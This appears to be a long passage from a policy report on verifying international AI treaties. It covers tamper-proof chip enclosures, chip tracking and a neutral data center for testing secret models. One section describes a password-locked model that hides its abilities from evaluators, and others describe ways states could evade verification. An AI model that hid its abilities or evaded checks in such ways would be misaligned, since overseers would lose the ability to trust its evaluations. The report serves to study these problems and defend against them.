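The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The British research agency ARIA commissioned their work. A FlexHEG puts each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can examine the code and data going in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

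The guarantee processors in a data center would exchange encrypted messages and combine their records. B might then receive a single signed statement that A trained a model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, without learning the exact amount or anything about the method. Such a narrow output should be the easiest kind for A to accept. A processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip could also repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 main processing units, to check that the chip follows its instructions.

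As the technology changes, the participating states could agree on new rules and install them as updates, without negotiating another treaty. Petrie and colleagues think the guarantee processors would also make agreements last longer, because even a powerful state couldn't abandon the rules quickly. It would first have to make many chips without the processors, and the other states might notice.

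They support this with a simple model of when cheating pays. An agreement would hold if B caught A quickly enough to limit A's chance of winning an AI race to 75%, if both expected at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and if winning was worth no more than 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, cheating in the least favorable of these cases is worth about

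$$0.75 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$$

times as much as complying, which is roughly break-even. So the argument depends heavily on how quickly the chips would expose a violation, and on both governments seeing the danger in similar terms.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. They also accept that a guarantee processor can't detect why someone is running a job. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks much the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

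The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main US standard for tamper protection, and those protect small security processors. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat.

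How strong the enclosure must be depends on the agreement. If B only wants to know what happened, the enclosure has to leave evidence of tampering that B can see in a later inspection. But if the chips have to keep A from breaking the rules in the future, the enclosure must disable them before A gets in. An agreement that relies on inspection could therefore use much simpler hardware, including the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use now.

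### Waiting for the makers

Harack and colleagues object that new on-chip features spread slowly, that they depend on NVIDIA and Huawei, and that neither side could rule out hidden functions.

The proposal's supporters largely agree about the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones from frontier AI work. If the makers started in January 2027, this would happen between autumn 2030 and late 2034. (Aarne also contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.) Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because data centers built this decade may still be running when more dangerous systems arrive.

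They therefore consider adding the guarantee processor to existing servers. It could plug into a spare slot or replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Amazon already uses its own network cards in some NVIDIA systems, so replacing the card might not require NVIDIA's help. But a processor there could monitor only the traffic that leaves the server, unless it could also read the AI chip's memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing, which is designed to keep other devices out, currently blocks that. A would have to choose between confidential computing and this monitoring, or persuade NVIDIA to support both.

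Trust also depends on the chips' makers. NVIDIA normally signs the firmware for its chips, and a US government could order it to sign a version that spies on A. China could ask the same of Huawei. To prevent this, the two sides could cancel the maker's key and require both governments to sign every update. Neither could then change the firmware alone, but either could block an urgent security fix. The power to block updates would matter more under Petrie and colleagues' design, which could disable a chip that misses a regular update, due perhaps every three months. If relations broke down and one government stopped signing, AI chips on both sides would stop working within months.

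So for several years, B could expect at most firmware changes and added devices. Export rules might speed up the arrival of secure chips. Petrie and colleagues hoped that American controls would create demand for them, and pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, which shows that demand created by export rules can be unreliable.

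### Does the finished chip match the design?

Harack and colleagues' third objection, that chips could contain hidden functions, would remain even if every maker cooperated. NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors. A few thousand extra ones could leak a key, which A would fear, or make the chip ignore its rules after it receives a particular signal, which B would fear.

To rule this out, the two sides have to establish that the design is harmless and that the finished chip matches it. Publishing the design would help with the first task, but chipmakers treat their designs as valuable secrets. They could publish only the part that handles security. Even then, Baker and colleagues note, B would have to confirm that this part actually controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

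For the second task, laboratories can already remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and reconstruct the circuit from the images. Chip companies use this method to investigate failures and patent disputes. It destroys the chip, so B would examine a random sample. If A had altered 1% of its 10,000 chips, B would need to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, this would cost about $9 million, a small expense for a treaty.

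Scanning them all would take much more work, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometers across. Baker and colleagues suggest removing the layers of many copies in parallel, so that each copy supplies an image of a different layer, or scanning only the security circuits. But a partial scan would miss a hidden function in the rest of the chip. If A's designer had put the same hidden function into every chip, the first sample B examined would contain it, but B would still have to recognize it.

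The chips' advertised speed also needs checking, because B's calculation of A's unexplained computing starts from what 10,000 chips can do in a month. If A's own designer has made them twice as fast as it claims, A could complete all its declared work in half the time and use the other half for undeclared work. B could compare the chips with known ones or calculate their speed from their circuits and clock rate.

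### Making a simple chip together

The two sides could avoid much of this by verifying a small security chip instead of the AI chip. They would design it together and make it in an older factory. It would have larger features and far fewer circuits than the AI chip, so each side could take random samples home and scan them completely. Observers from both sides could watch production. The two sides would also have more choice about where to make the chip, because many more countries have older factories than have the most advanced ones.

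FPGAs, the programmable chips that Cankaya suggests for network taps, offer a variation on this. Their regular structure makes a physical change easier to spot, and the two sides can arrange the same logic in several ways, which makes it hard for a factory to plan sabotage. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers and running the same check on all three, so that two sound processors could outvote a compromised one. But each extra manufacturer is another that might hide something in its chip, and a compromised processor might still disrupt the AI chip.

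These chips would be trustworthy but slow. A guarantee processor that handles all the traffic through a modern network card has to keep up with 800 gigabits a second, and older circuits may be able to process only a sample of that traffic. The processor also has to get accurate information from an unverified AI chip. Placing it on the only route in and out of the AI chip helps because everything the chip sends then passes through it, but the chip could still misreport what it does internally.

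A jointly made chip therefore does much the same job as a network tap, but from a better position. This seems the most promising direction for research on chips, because the AI chip's maker wouldn't have to reveal its design and the same small chip could go into taps, power meters and tamper-proof enclosures. Someone would still have to show that two rival governments can run a production line together and both trust the chips it makes.

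### What would make on-chip features strong enough

After TEE.fail, an agreement can't rely mainly on the chips on sale in 2026. Their reports are still useful as extra evidence, because A would have to make any false reports match the traffic records and power readings. Researchers would have to attack a new generation of chips under the treaty's conditions, where the attacker owns the building, before an agreement could rely mainly on them.

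Several teams, including some from each government, would get a few hundred sealed servers, full control of the software and at least a year. A team would win by getting B to accept a report of work that never ran, or by running a job that left no record. The rewards would have to be large. According to Baker and colleagues, chip companies rarely offer more than $100,000, about the price of three AI chips, for even a critical flaw. If a team did extract a key, the test should also show whether the damage was limited to that server.

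The scanning methods need a blind trial. A factory would produce batches of a chip, some with deliberate changes known only to the organizers. Laboratories from both sides would have to find nearly all the changed batches within a few weeks and rarely flag a clean one. A trial on a simple chip from an older factory could come first. If the laboratories failed even that trial, on-chip verification between rivals would have little chance of working.

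Good results would justify relying on the features only in data centers where nearly all the chips have them. If 3,000 of A's 10,000 chips are older models without the features, B would learn nothing about those chips from attestation. A could switch them off under supervision, or B could check them with external devices. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether external checks can cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

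## A neutral data center for checking secret models and code

Taps, replays and signed reports all require A to produce the real data behind a record once B challenges it. That data could be a model's weights, its training data, its code or its users' conversations. Since A won't show these to B, they need a place where B's tests can run on A's data and only the verdict comes out.

Harack and colleagues propose checking secret models and code in a neutral data center. A third country or an international body would run it, both sides would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. They call its development a major crux for the future of AI verification. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and list it among the work governments would have to start early.

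### A check from delivery to erasure

Suppose A wants to add a new model to the approved list. The agreement bars models that give serious help with making biological weapons, and B has written 1,000 secret questions to test for this. A has already given B a hash of the model's weights. A check could then go like this:

1. A encrypts the weights, copies them onto a drive and sends the key separately. B does the same with its questions.
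2. Machines in the facility decrypt the weights, hash them and compare the result with A's commitment.
3. An agreed program puts B's questions to the model, scores the answers and compares the total with a limit that both sides set beforehand.
4. The program releases a pass or a fail to both sides at the same moment.
5. The facility erases the weights, the questions and the answers.

Careful developers might have to send a drive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) keeps high-risk models in closed-off networks, each inside a single building, and requires any transfer too large for the network's outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media.

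Both sides have reasons to cheat at every step.

| Step | What A could try | What B could try | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Send a weaker model than the one it committed to | Copy the drive on the way | The hash, and keys that travel separately |
| Matching | Swap the model after the hash check | Claim that a correct hash is wrong | Each side's machine hashes the copy that will run |
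| Testing | Read the questions to prepare for next time | Add questions about A's secrets | Sealed machines, and checks on the tests |
| Release | Block or alter a bad result | Hide data in the timing or in errors | Both sides compare results before release |
| Erasure | Keep the questions | Keep the weights | Memory wipes and destroyed drives |

The hash shows only that A delivered the model it committed to. A could commit to a harmless model and give its users a different one. To rule this out, B can use recomputation to check that the weights that passed the test also reproduce a random sample of the replies A's data center later sends out.

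Each pass or fail gives B one bit of information. If B received a separate result for each of the 3,200 monthly checks in the earlier example, it could learn up to 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. That is far too little to reveal a model, but enough to reveal a typical encryption key, which has only 256 bits. It would be safer to combine a month's results into one verdict and release details only after a failure.

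Errors can also leak information. B could program its machine to crash when A's data contains something of interest. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per fault and suggests that the two sides agree on a limit and investigate if faults exceed it. But if B can see which of 3,200 checks failed, a single fault could leak almost 12 bits, so the facility should also hide which check failed until an investigation begins.

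### Whose machines run the tests

Harack and colleagues would run the tests with confidential computing. Researchers have broken this protection on current chips, but they needed physical access. Neither side would be alone with the machines in a jointly guarded room, so confidential computing is more credible there than in A's own building. The tests are also fairly small jobs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers confidential computing better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to verifying a whole training run, at least until it works reliably across a cluster.

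Cankaya doesn't think rivals should trust any shared chip. He notes that researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. So in his design, A, B and a third party each supply one of the three groups of computers described earlier, and nothing leaves the room until the groups' results agree.

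This means that A's unencrypted weights are on a machine that B built. A is protected only because B's machine has no way to send them out, so the design puts most of its effort into the cables:

- B's challenges arrive through a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and A watches for any light traveling backward.
- As with the network taps, a glass splitter lets A compare everything that leaves with its own results.
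- A device that A controls turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light, then sends it on at a set or random time. This removes any message that B's machine has hidden in the brightness or timing.
- A last splitter sends a copy back to B's machine, which checks that A's device hasn't changed the result.

One advantage of a glass splitter is that both sides can examine it under a microscope, which they can't do with the billions of transistors in an AI chip. But the three groups of computers protect each other only if they don't share a weakness, and few companies make chips that can run a large model. If all three groups used the same maker's chips and software, one hidden flaw could affect them all.

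### Building the room and watching it

Both sides would have to watch the construction. In 1985 the United States stopped work on a new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices in the structure. Soviet workers had cast some of the concrete sections without American supervision. Nuclear inspectors already compare facilities with their declared designs and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar visits for AI data centers. The two sides could save time by converting an existing building instead, but Harack and colleagues warn that checking every inch of it might use up some of the time saved.

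If A and B test a server separately, whichever side goes second could alter it after the first has finished. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly run workshop where engineers from both sides test the equipment together. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a partner in joint work could secretly build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. How easily the other side could find the flaw would depend on the tool, which is another reason to keep the equipment simple.

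Inspectors would do most of their work before the facility opens. They would return when someone needs to replace a part, when either side demands a visit, and at random times. Between visits, sensors would monitor the facility for tampering. Harack and colleagues list most of the sensors below, though what each might reveal or leak is partly a matter of judgment.

| Sensor | What it could reveal | What it could leak |
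|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and infrared cameras | Someone opening a case or moving a cable | Anything on a screen |
| Accelerometers and microphones | Drilling, or someone moving a rack | Sounds that change with the computation |
| Radio receivers | A hidden transmitter | Stray signals from the chips |
| Power meter | Machines working when they should be idle | Parts of the secret data, if it takes readings fast enough |

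Harack and colleagues cite research in which someone could extract data from a chip by reading its power use 1,000 times a second, even with confidential computing on. Power totals over longer periods don't carry the same risk. Cankaya proposes keeping the radio and sound readings inside the building and letting the sensors send out only an alarm. Someone could cut the alarm's wire, so the system would also need to send a regular signal confirming that it still works.

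Several sensors together can be much harder to defeat than any one of them. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheater has a 20% chance of defeating one safeguard and a 5% chance of defeating another. If the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1%. They would not be independent if one bribed guard could switch off both, so each side should control some of the sensors. Cankaya adds that inspectors could work in teams from different backgrounds and watch each other. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining such physical measures, including tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access, with attestation across a whole data center.

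Harack and colleagues have not resolved how to monitor a facility that has no outside connection. Cutting every connection protects the secrets inside, but then nobody outside can tell whether the monitoring still works. The practical solution is probably to allow a few very narrow outgoing connections and watch them closely.

Nuclear inspections suggest that states can accept this much intrusion. Baker recounts that states have allowed cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country opened the front of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. In a data center, the host could cover anything sensitive and leave the cables and seals in view.

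Erasing data is easier here than in A's main data center because the facility can be small. A one-terabyte model fits on one or two servers. The memory wipes described earlier would clear the servers between checks, and the staff could shred the drives. AI chips and circuit boards may contain small permanent memories that a wipe misses, so no equipment should leave the building intact.

### In A's territory or in a third country

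Harack and colleagues think a neutral country might be one of the best overall locations. Cankaya puts the checking room inside A's own data center, so A's confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

Whether to use a room in A's building or a neutral site depends on whose secrets are at greater risk. A room in A's building makes sense when B only wants to repeat some of A's logged jobs, because A has to expose its weights and its customers' prompts while B brings almost no secrets of its own. But when B tests what a model can do, it uses hidden questions that lose their value if A reads them even once, so B has good reason to want a neutral site. An agreement could use both, with most checks done in A's building and the rare, sensitive ones done abroad at the neutral site.

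The host can always seize a building on its own territory, so each side might insist on the right to wipe or destroy everything in the facility that stores data. A could abuse that right to stop a test it expected to fail, so the agreement should treat the challenge as unanswered until A brings the data back. A's earlier commitment ensures that A must bring back the same data. Harack and colleagues also suggest building facilities in several countries, so that no host could gain much by threatening to close one.

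Harack and colleagues also suggest that states could move some of their ordinary AI work to neutral sites. A state's data would then already be where the tests run. The state would also lose the chips it had moved there if it abandoned the agreement, which would make its promise more believable. Few governments would want to begin by taking that risk, and Harack and colleagues imagine both sides moving their chips gradually and in step.

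### Sealed containers for armed forces

Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces that won't reveal where their chips are could put them in a standard shipping container. Engineers from both sides would check the hardware in the shared workshop, seal the container and switch on its monitoring. A could then take the container anywhere, and it would keep sending evidence through a network that A runs. B would therefore know what the container holds and what it is doing, but not where it is.

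The evidence could still reveal the container's location. B could set off a small artificial earthquake and check when the container's sensors recorded it. Seismic waves travel through rock at roughly 6 kilometers a second, so a record accurate to one second would show the distance to within about 6 kilometers. A few such events would be enough to find the container. If the record were accurate only to the minute, the uncertainty would be about 360 kilometers. Harack and colleagues suggest using less precise sensors, adding shielding, and analyzing the readings only with agreed programs that don't disclose them.

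Repairs would be awkward, since nobody could open the container without taking it back to the workshop. If one chip in a hundred failed each month, a container with 72 chips would lose about eight in a year, so A would have to pack spares or accept gradually losing computing power.

B also needs a rule for when the signal stops. Harack and colleagues suggest that a container should have to be returned for inspection if its signal stops for longer than an agreed time. For a limit on training compute, that time could be fairly long, because at the chip speed assumed earlier, 72 chips could do about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in a week, less than 2% of the treaty's 10²⁴ threshold. For a ban on a particular military use, even an hour could matter.

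Tampering is a harder problem. Harack and colleagues warn elsewhere in their report that unrestricted physical access undermines any control built into hardware. A would be alone with the container for months, while B would depend entirely on seals and sensors it could not visit. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, and it seems best suited to a modest rule. For example, the two sides could agree to train models only in buildings with known locations and use the containers only to run finished models. B would then need less detail from the containers. If the agreement collapsed, each side's training sites would be exposed but some of its military systems would stay hidden, which would reduce the temptation to strike first.

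### What the facility can test

The neutral data center could examine more than the finished model.

| A's data | What tests could show | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether it can do something forbidden, as it is or after further training | Abilities that no test brought out |
| Training data | Whether it contains known forbidden material | Whether another model wrote it |
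| Code | Whether it contains known tricks, and how well it learns from public data | Tricks that nobody has thought of |
| Inference logs | Whether the approved model wrote the replies, and whether anyone used it for something forbidden | Whether an outside website really sent what the log records |

The tests of training data and code can support each other. The facility could train a small model using public code and a random sample of A's data, to check whether the data matches A's description. It could also train one using A's secret code and public data. If that model performed much better than A's declarations suggest, B would know that A's method is stronger than A admits.

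Cankaya would have AI systems read the sampled inference logs and look for forbidden uses. As long as A keeps the records, B can check them again later with better software, so A has to evade future tests as well as today's.

Harack and colleagues accept that their system alone can't verify work that uses websites or other outside tools. If a model searched the web during a job, the facility can replay the job with the web pages in A's log, but it can't tell whether A invented those pages. This limitation will matter more as AI models do more of their work with outside tools.

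People could handle some cases that software can't settle. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments inspect their source code in tightly controlled rooms. Harack and colleagues imagine an assessor who studies selected data inside the facility and sends out a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. Because a person's memory can't be wiped, assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for several years, or in an extreme case live under guard. People can't make much sense of a model's weights by reading them, so assessors would be most useful for short documents, such as A's plan for how it will use a model.

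### Who checks the checkers?

B can't show A its questions, but A has to know that the questions test only what B declared. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that secretly checks whether A's model recognizes a certain camouflage pattern. The result could reveal a weakness in A's armed forces.

Reading the test program together solves part of this. A's engineers can confirm that the program releases only a pass or a fail, stores nothing and contacts nobody. But they can't tell from the code what the hidden questions are. If the program uses another AI model to grade the answers, they also can't tell much about how that model will grade them.

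A single pass or fail limits what B can learn, but B can choose which questions determine the result. Suppose B chooses 980 of its 1,000 questions so that it can predict their results, leaving the other 20 to decide whether the model passes. B then learns about those 20 from the verdict. A neutral expert who opened 100 of the questions at random would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and B would have to replace the 100 afterward. If B had planted only one question, the chance would be 10%. The expert would also have to recognize the question as improper, which might be difficult if B worded it well.

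Another approach is meta-evaluation, which tests the test itself. For example, a neutral group could prepare two public models that differ only in their knowledge of biology, and B's hidden questions should distinguish them. The group could also prepare two models that differ only in their knowledge of military vehicles, and the hidden questions should give both the same result. If they don't, B would have to explain why.

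This would catch careless spying but miss anything its designers didn't think to look for. Because the meta-evaluations are public, B can also write questions that get past them. Harack and colleagues suggest that several countries could prepare secret meta-evaluations and use them only after B has committed to its questions. Each secret meta-evaluation would work only once, since B would learn from it. Harack and colleagues also suggest replacing some of B's questions with open ones on the same subject and looking for a sudden change in the results.

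These methods don't completely solve the problem, because somebody also has to check the meta-evaluations. Harack and colleagues say that a robust solution is beyond the scope of their report, and they describe no experiments. The methods would probably make spying through tests harder and more likely to cause embarrassment. It is much less certain that a government would risk its most valuable model on that protection.

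A could also refuse any test it disliked. It needs that right to protect itself, but a dishonest A could use it to avoid a test it would fail. Harack and colleagues point out that refusing an obviously harmless test would look suspicious. The agreement could allow A a few refusals a year and require B to offer a substitute test each time.

### Why a pass proves less than a fail

Even a perfect facility can only run the tests that exist. Tests of ability give a lower limit on what a model can do, because users often keep finding new abilities for months after its release. If the developer wants to hide an ability, the gap between tested and actual ability can be much larger. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs poorly unless the request contains a password that only A knows. B can't guess a long random password, and in 2025 Harack and colleagues considered it unclear whether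 even skilled people with full access to the model, data and code would notice the trick.

A could also split a forbidden ability among several models that each look harmless, or use one model to write training data for a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of evaluation was still young, and that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if the security problems were solved. More capable models don't remove these limits, since a test still samples only a small part of what a model can do.

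A failed test is therefore good evidence that a model breaks the rule, but a pass is weak evidence that it complies. An agreement is more reliable if it limits things that B can check more directly, such as how much compute A used for training and which model served its users. Harack and colleagues suggest capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest one that could plausibly pose a serious threat, which would leave a margin for abilities that the tests miss.

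### A trial that fits in one room

Nobody appears to have built a neutral data center or published a full estimate of its cost. Cankaya wants his whole system, including the network taps, to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For A's 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% would be $3 million. These figures are targets, not estimates. He has not yet decided where B's end of the link should be or how to protect it.

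The closest detailed design may be RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which divides a data center into strictly separate parts, connects them with one-way links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says builders could start now with proven technology, and recommends making prototypes. The fixed software and restricted access would be inconvenient for most businesses but would suit a verification facility well. But a neutral data center also has to satisfy two governments that suspect each other of trying to steal secrets.

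A first trial could be small. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that if secure chips are scarce, states could reserve them for testing finished models. The trial could likewise be limited to testing one finished, openly available model on three small groups of servers from different suppliers. The organizers would hide a random 256-bit key in the model's weights. One team, playing B, would try to extract the key, while another, playing A, would try to pass off a forbidden model as an approved one. Each team would control its own machines and have about six months.

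To pass, the facility would have to catch every swapped model, reveal no more of the key than the agreed verdicts allow, and run reliably. About 300,000 honest checks without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 100,000 fails by accident. Running these checks would take only about 250 chip-hours for each group of servers, at the check size assumed earlier.

The organizers should add a trial of the tests themselves, where the evidence is weakest. The team playing B would submit a few hundred sets of hidden questions, some with a forbidden purpose, and the team playing A would have to find nearly all the forbidden sets without reading the rest. If A's team failed, states could still use the facility to repeat logged jobs, which doesn't require secret questions. If the key got out, states couldn't safely bring real weights into the facility and would have to rely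 on zero-knowledge proofs or on rules that B can check from outside the machines.

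## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

A could pass every check described so far and still train a forbidden model in a building that B doesn't know about. B can't prove that no such building exists, so it can only try to estimate the most computing power A could be hiding and judge whether that would be enough to break the treaty.

### How big a hidden cluster has to be

Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100, and assume that A gets 40% of that in practice. In a year the chip does

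$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.26 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP.}$$

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs about 800 chips for a year, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 40,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that each chip draws about one kilowatt. Most of the last column below comes from their July 2026 assessment of how visible such sites are.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Chips for one year | Power | Seen from outside |
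|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.08 megawatts | Fits in a 12-meter container, nothing distinctive |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.8 megawatts | Cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 40 megawatts | Large cooling plant, visible unless A hides it |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 80 megawatts | Visible, and difficult to hide |

The treaty in the running case sets its limit at the level in the top row. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a strict limit on training: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A lower limit covers more models, but it also means that B has to find something the size of a container in a parking lot instead of an industrial site. A can use an even smaller site by training for longer, since half as many chips can do the same work in two years instead of one.

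### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of data centers, partly because a building full of AI chips may look like any other data center. Under full accounting, each chip would get an identity number at the factory, and a registry would record its testing, packaging, sale, installation and destruction. The number of chips made should then equal the number in declared buildings plus the number scrapped. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in a similar way.

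Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work for new chips even if the treaty's limit falls, because so few factories can make them. If a factory refused to allow tracking, the states could halt its production. Secret factories might become possible once much simpler chips are enough for a violation, but these factories would still be easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has located the buildings for only about 15% of all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

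A million chips could do 25 runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Public records can't rule out a very large secret project, though the chips almost certainly don't all belong to one. To rule out a single run of that size, B would need to account for all but 40,000 of the 20.2 million chips, or 99.8%. Ruling out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require accounting for 99.996%.

Smuggling is one way that chips escape tracking. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into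 China in 2024, which would be about 10% of the country's training capacity. The higher estimates it cites reach 40%.

NVIDIA disputes the importance of this trade. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 NVIDIA chips, including 32 of the recent B300 model, through monitoring pages that their operators had left open at internet addresses in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports NVIDIA's reply that the diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent. NVIDIA may be right that this matters little next to the computing China already has. For a treaty it could matter a lot, because half of one percent of Epoch's total would be about 100,000 chips. (NVIDIA didn't say what the percentage was a share of.)

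Records can also be wrong from the first sale. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC knew exactly how many chips it had made but apparently not who was buying them, so a registry has to include verified buyer identities as well as chip counts.

### Counting chips in the racks

Somebody also has to check the registry against the actual chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that the US could introduce within about a year. It rates tracing shipping documents as low in effectiveness, because sellers can forge them, and video inspections as medium. It rates on-site inspections as high, but they require the most intrusive access.

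Even inspectors who examine servers in person can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved placing non-working replicas of the missing servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

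Inspectors should therefore make a chip do something, such as sign a fresh random number with its secret key. If 200 of A's 10,000 chips were dummies, B would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by testing 149 chips at random. A missing chip is a strong hint that a hidden data center exists, though B still wouldn't know where it is.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing chips at random from the records and telling their owners to send them back at short notice. If 1% of the chips on A's list had gone elsewhere, about 300 requests would give B the same 95% chance. This would be much cheaper than visiting every site, though A would lose the use of each chip while it was away.

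A could also have more chips than it declared. Baker says A could hide them at a declared site among the other chips in the server room, in an area that supposedly contains none, or in a secret room. B would need to count everything in the server room, search the rest of the building and use satellites to watch for undeclared construction. B could also monitor purchases of data-center equipment, since a hidden cluster would need this equipment as well as chips.

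### Timing a chip's reply

Inspectors can't visit every site, so several researchers have proposed checking a chip's location remotely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, set out the usual method. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives two milliseconds after a server sends a request, the signal can have covered at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. In practice, signals move more slowly through glass fiber, cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, which is why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats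 converting delay into distance as one of the main technical problems.

Smugglers can delay a chip's reply to a server, but they can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be next to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Any added delay enlarges the area where the chip could be. This partly answers the objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) that smugglers could route location signals through proxies. A proxy can disguise an internet address, as Lava warns about its own findings, but it also lengthens the signal's journey and so adds delay.

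A could leave something in the permitted place that answers for the chip. It would need the chip's secret key or a way to use another chip's signature. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that doing this for thousands of chips would be costly, so the location check still deters large smuggling operations. That seems right for smugglers, but it is less reassuring about a state, given how cheaply researchers broke the attestation on current servers in 2025.

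*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that this method would need only several dozen landmark servers and would cost less than $1 million over several years. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough for an export official who wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but B needs to know which building the chip is in, because A's secret site could be ten miles from its declared one.

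Timing also can't find a chip that doesn't respond. The missing response only leaves a gap in the registry for inspectors to follow up. Chips in warehouses or in transit don't respond either, so B would have to allow for some gaps with innocent explanations.

### Where US law and practice stand

The US may soon create part of such a registry through the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. The bill was introduced in Congress in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act. Congress still had to pass that act, as it has every year for half a century.

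The March text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but it doesn't specifically require location tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits would count as such a mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes two objections that matter for treaties. The first is that periodic visits give a cheat time to prepare, so some should be random. The second is that the text allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Such a record would be the most useful part of the law for a future Verifier.

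Industry's position has shifted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

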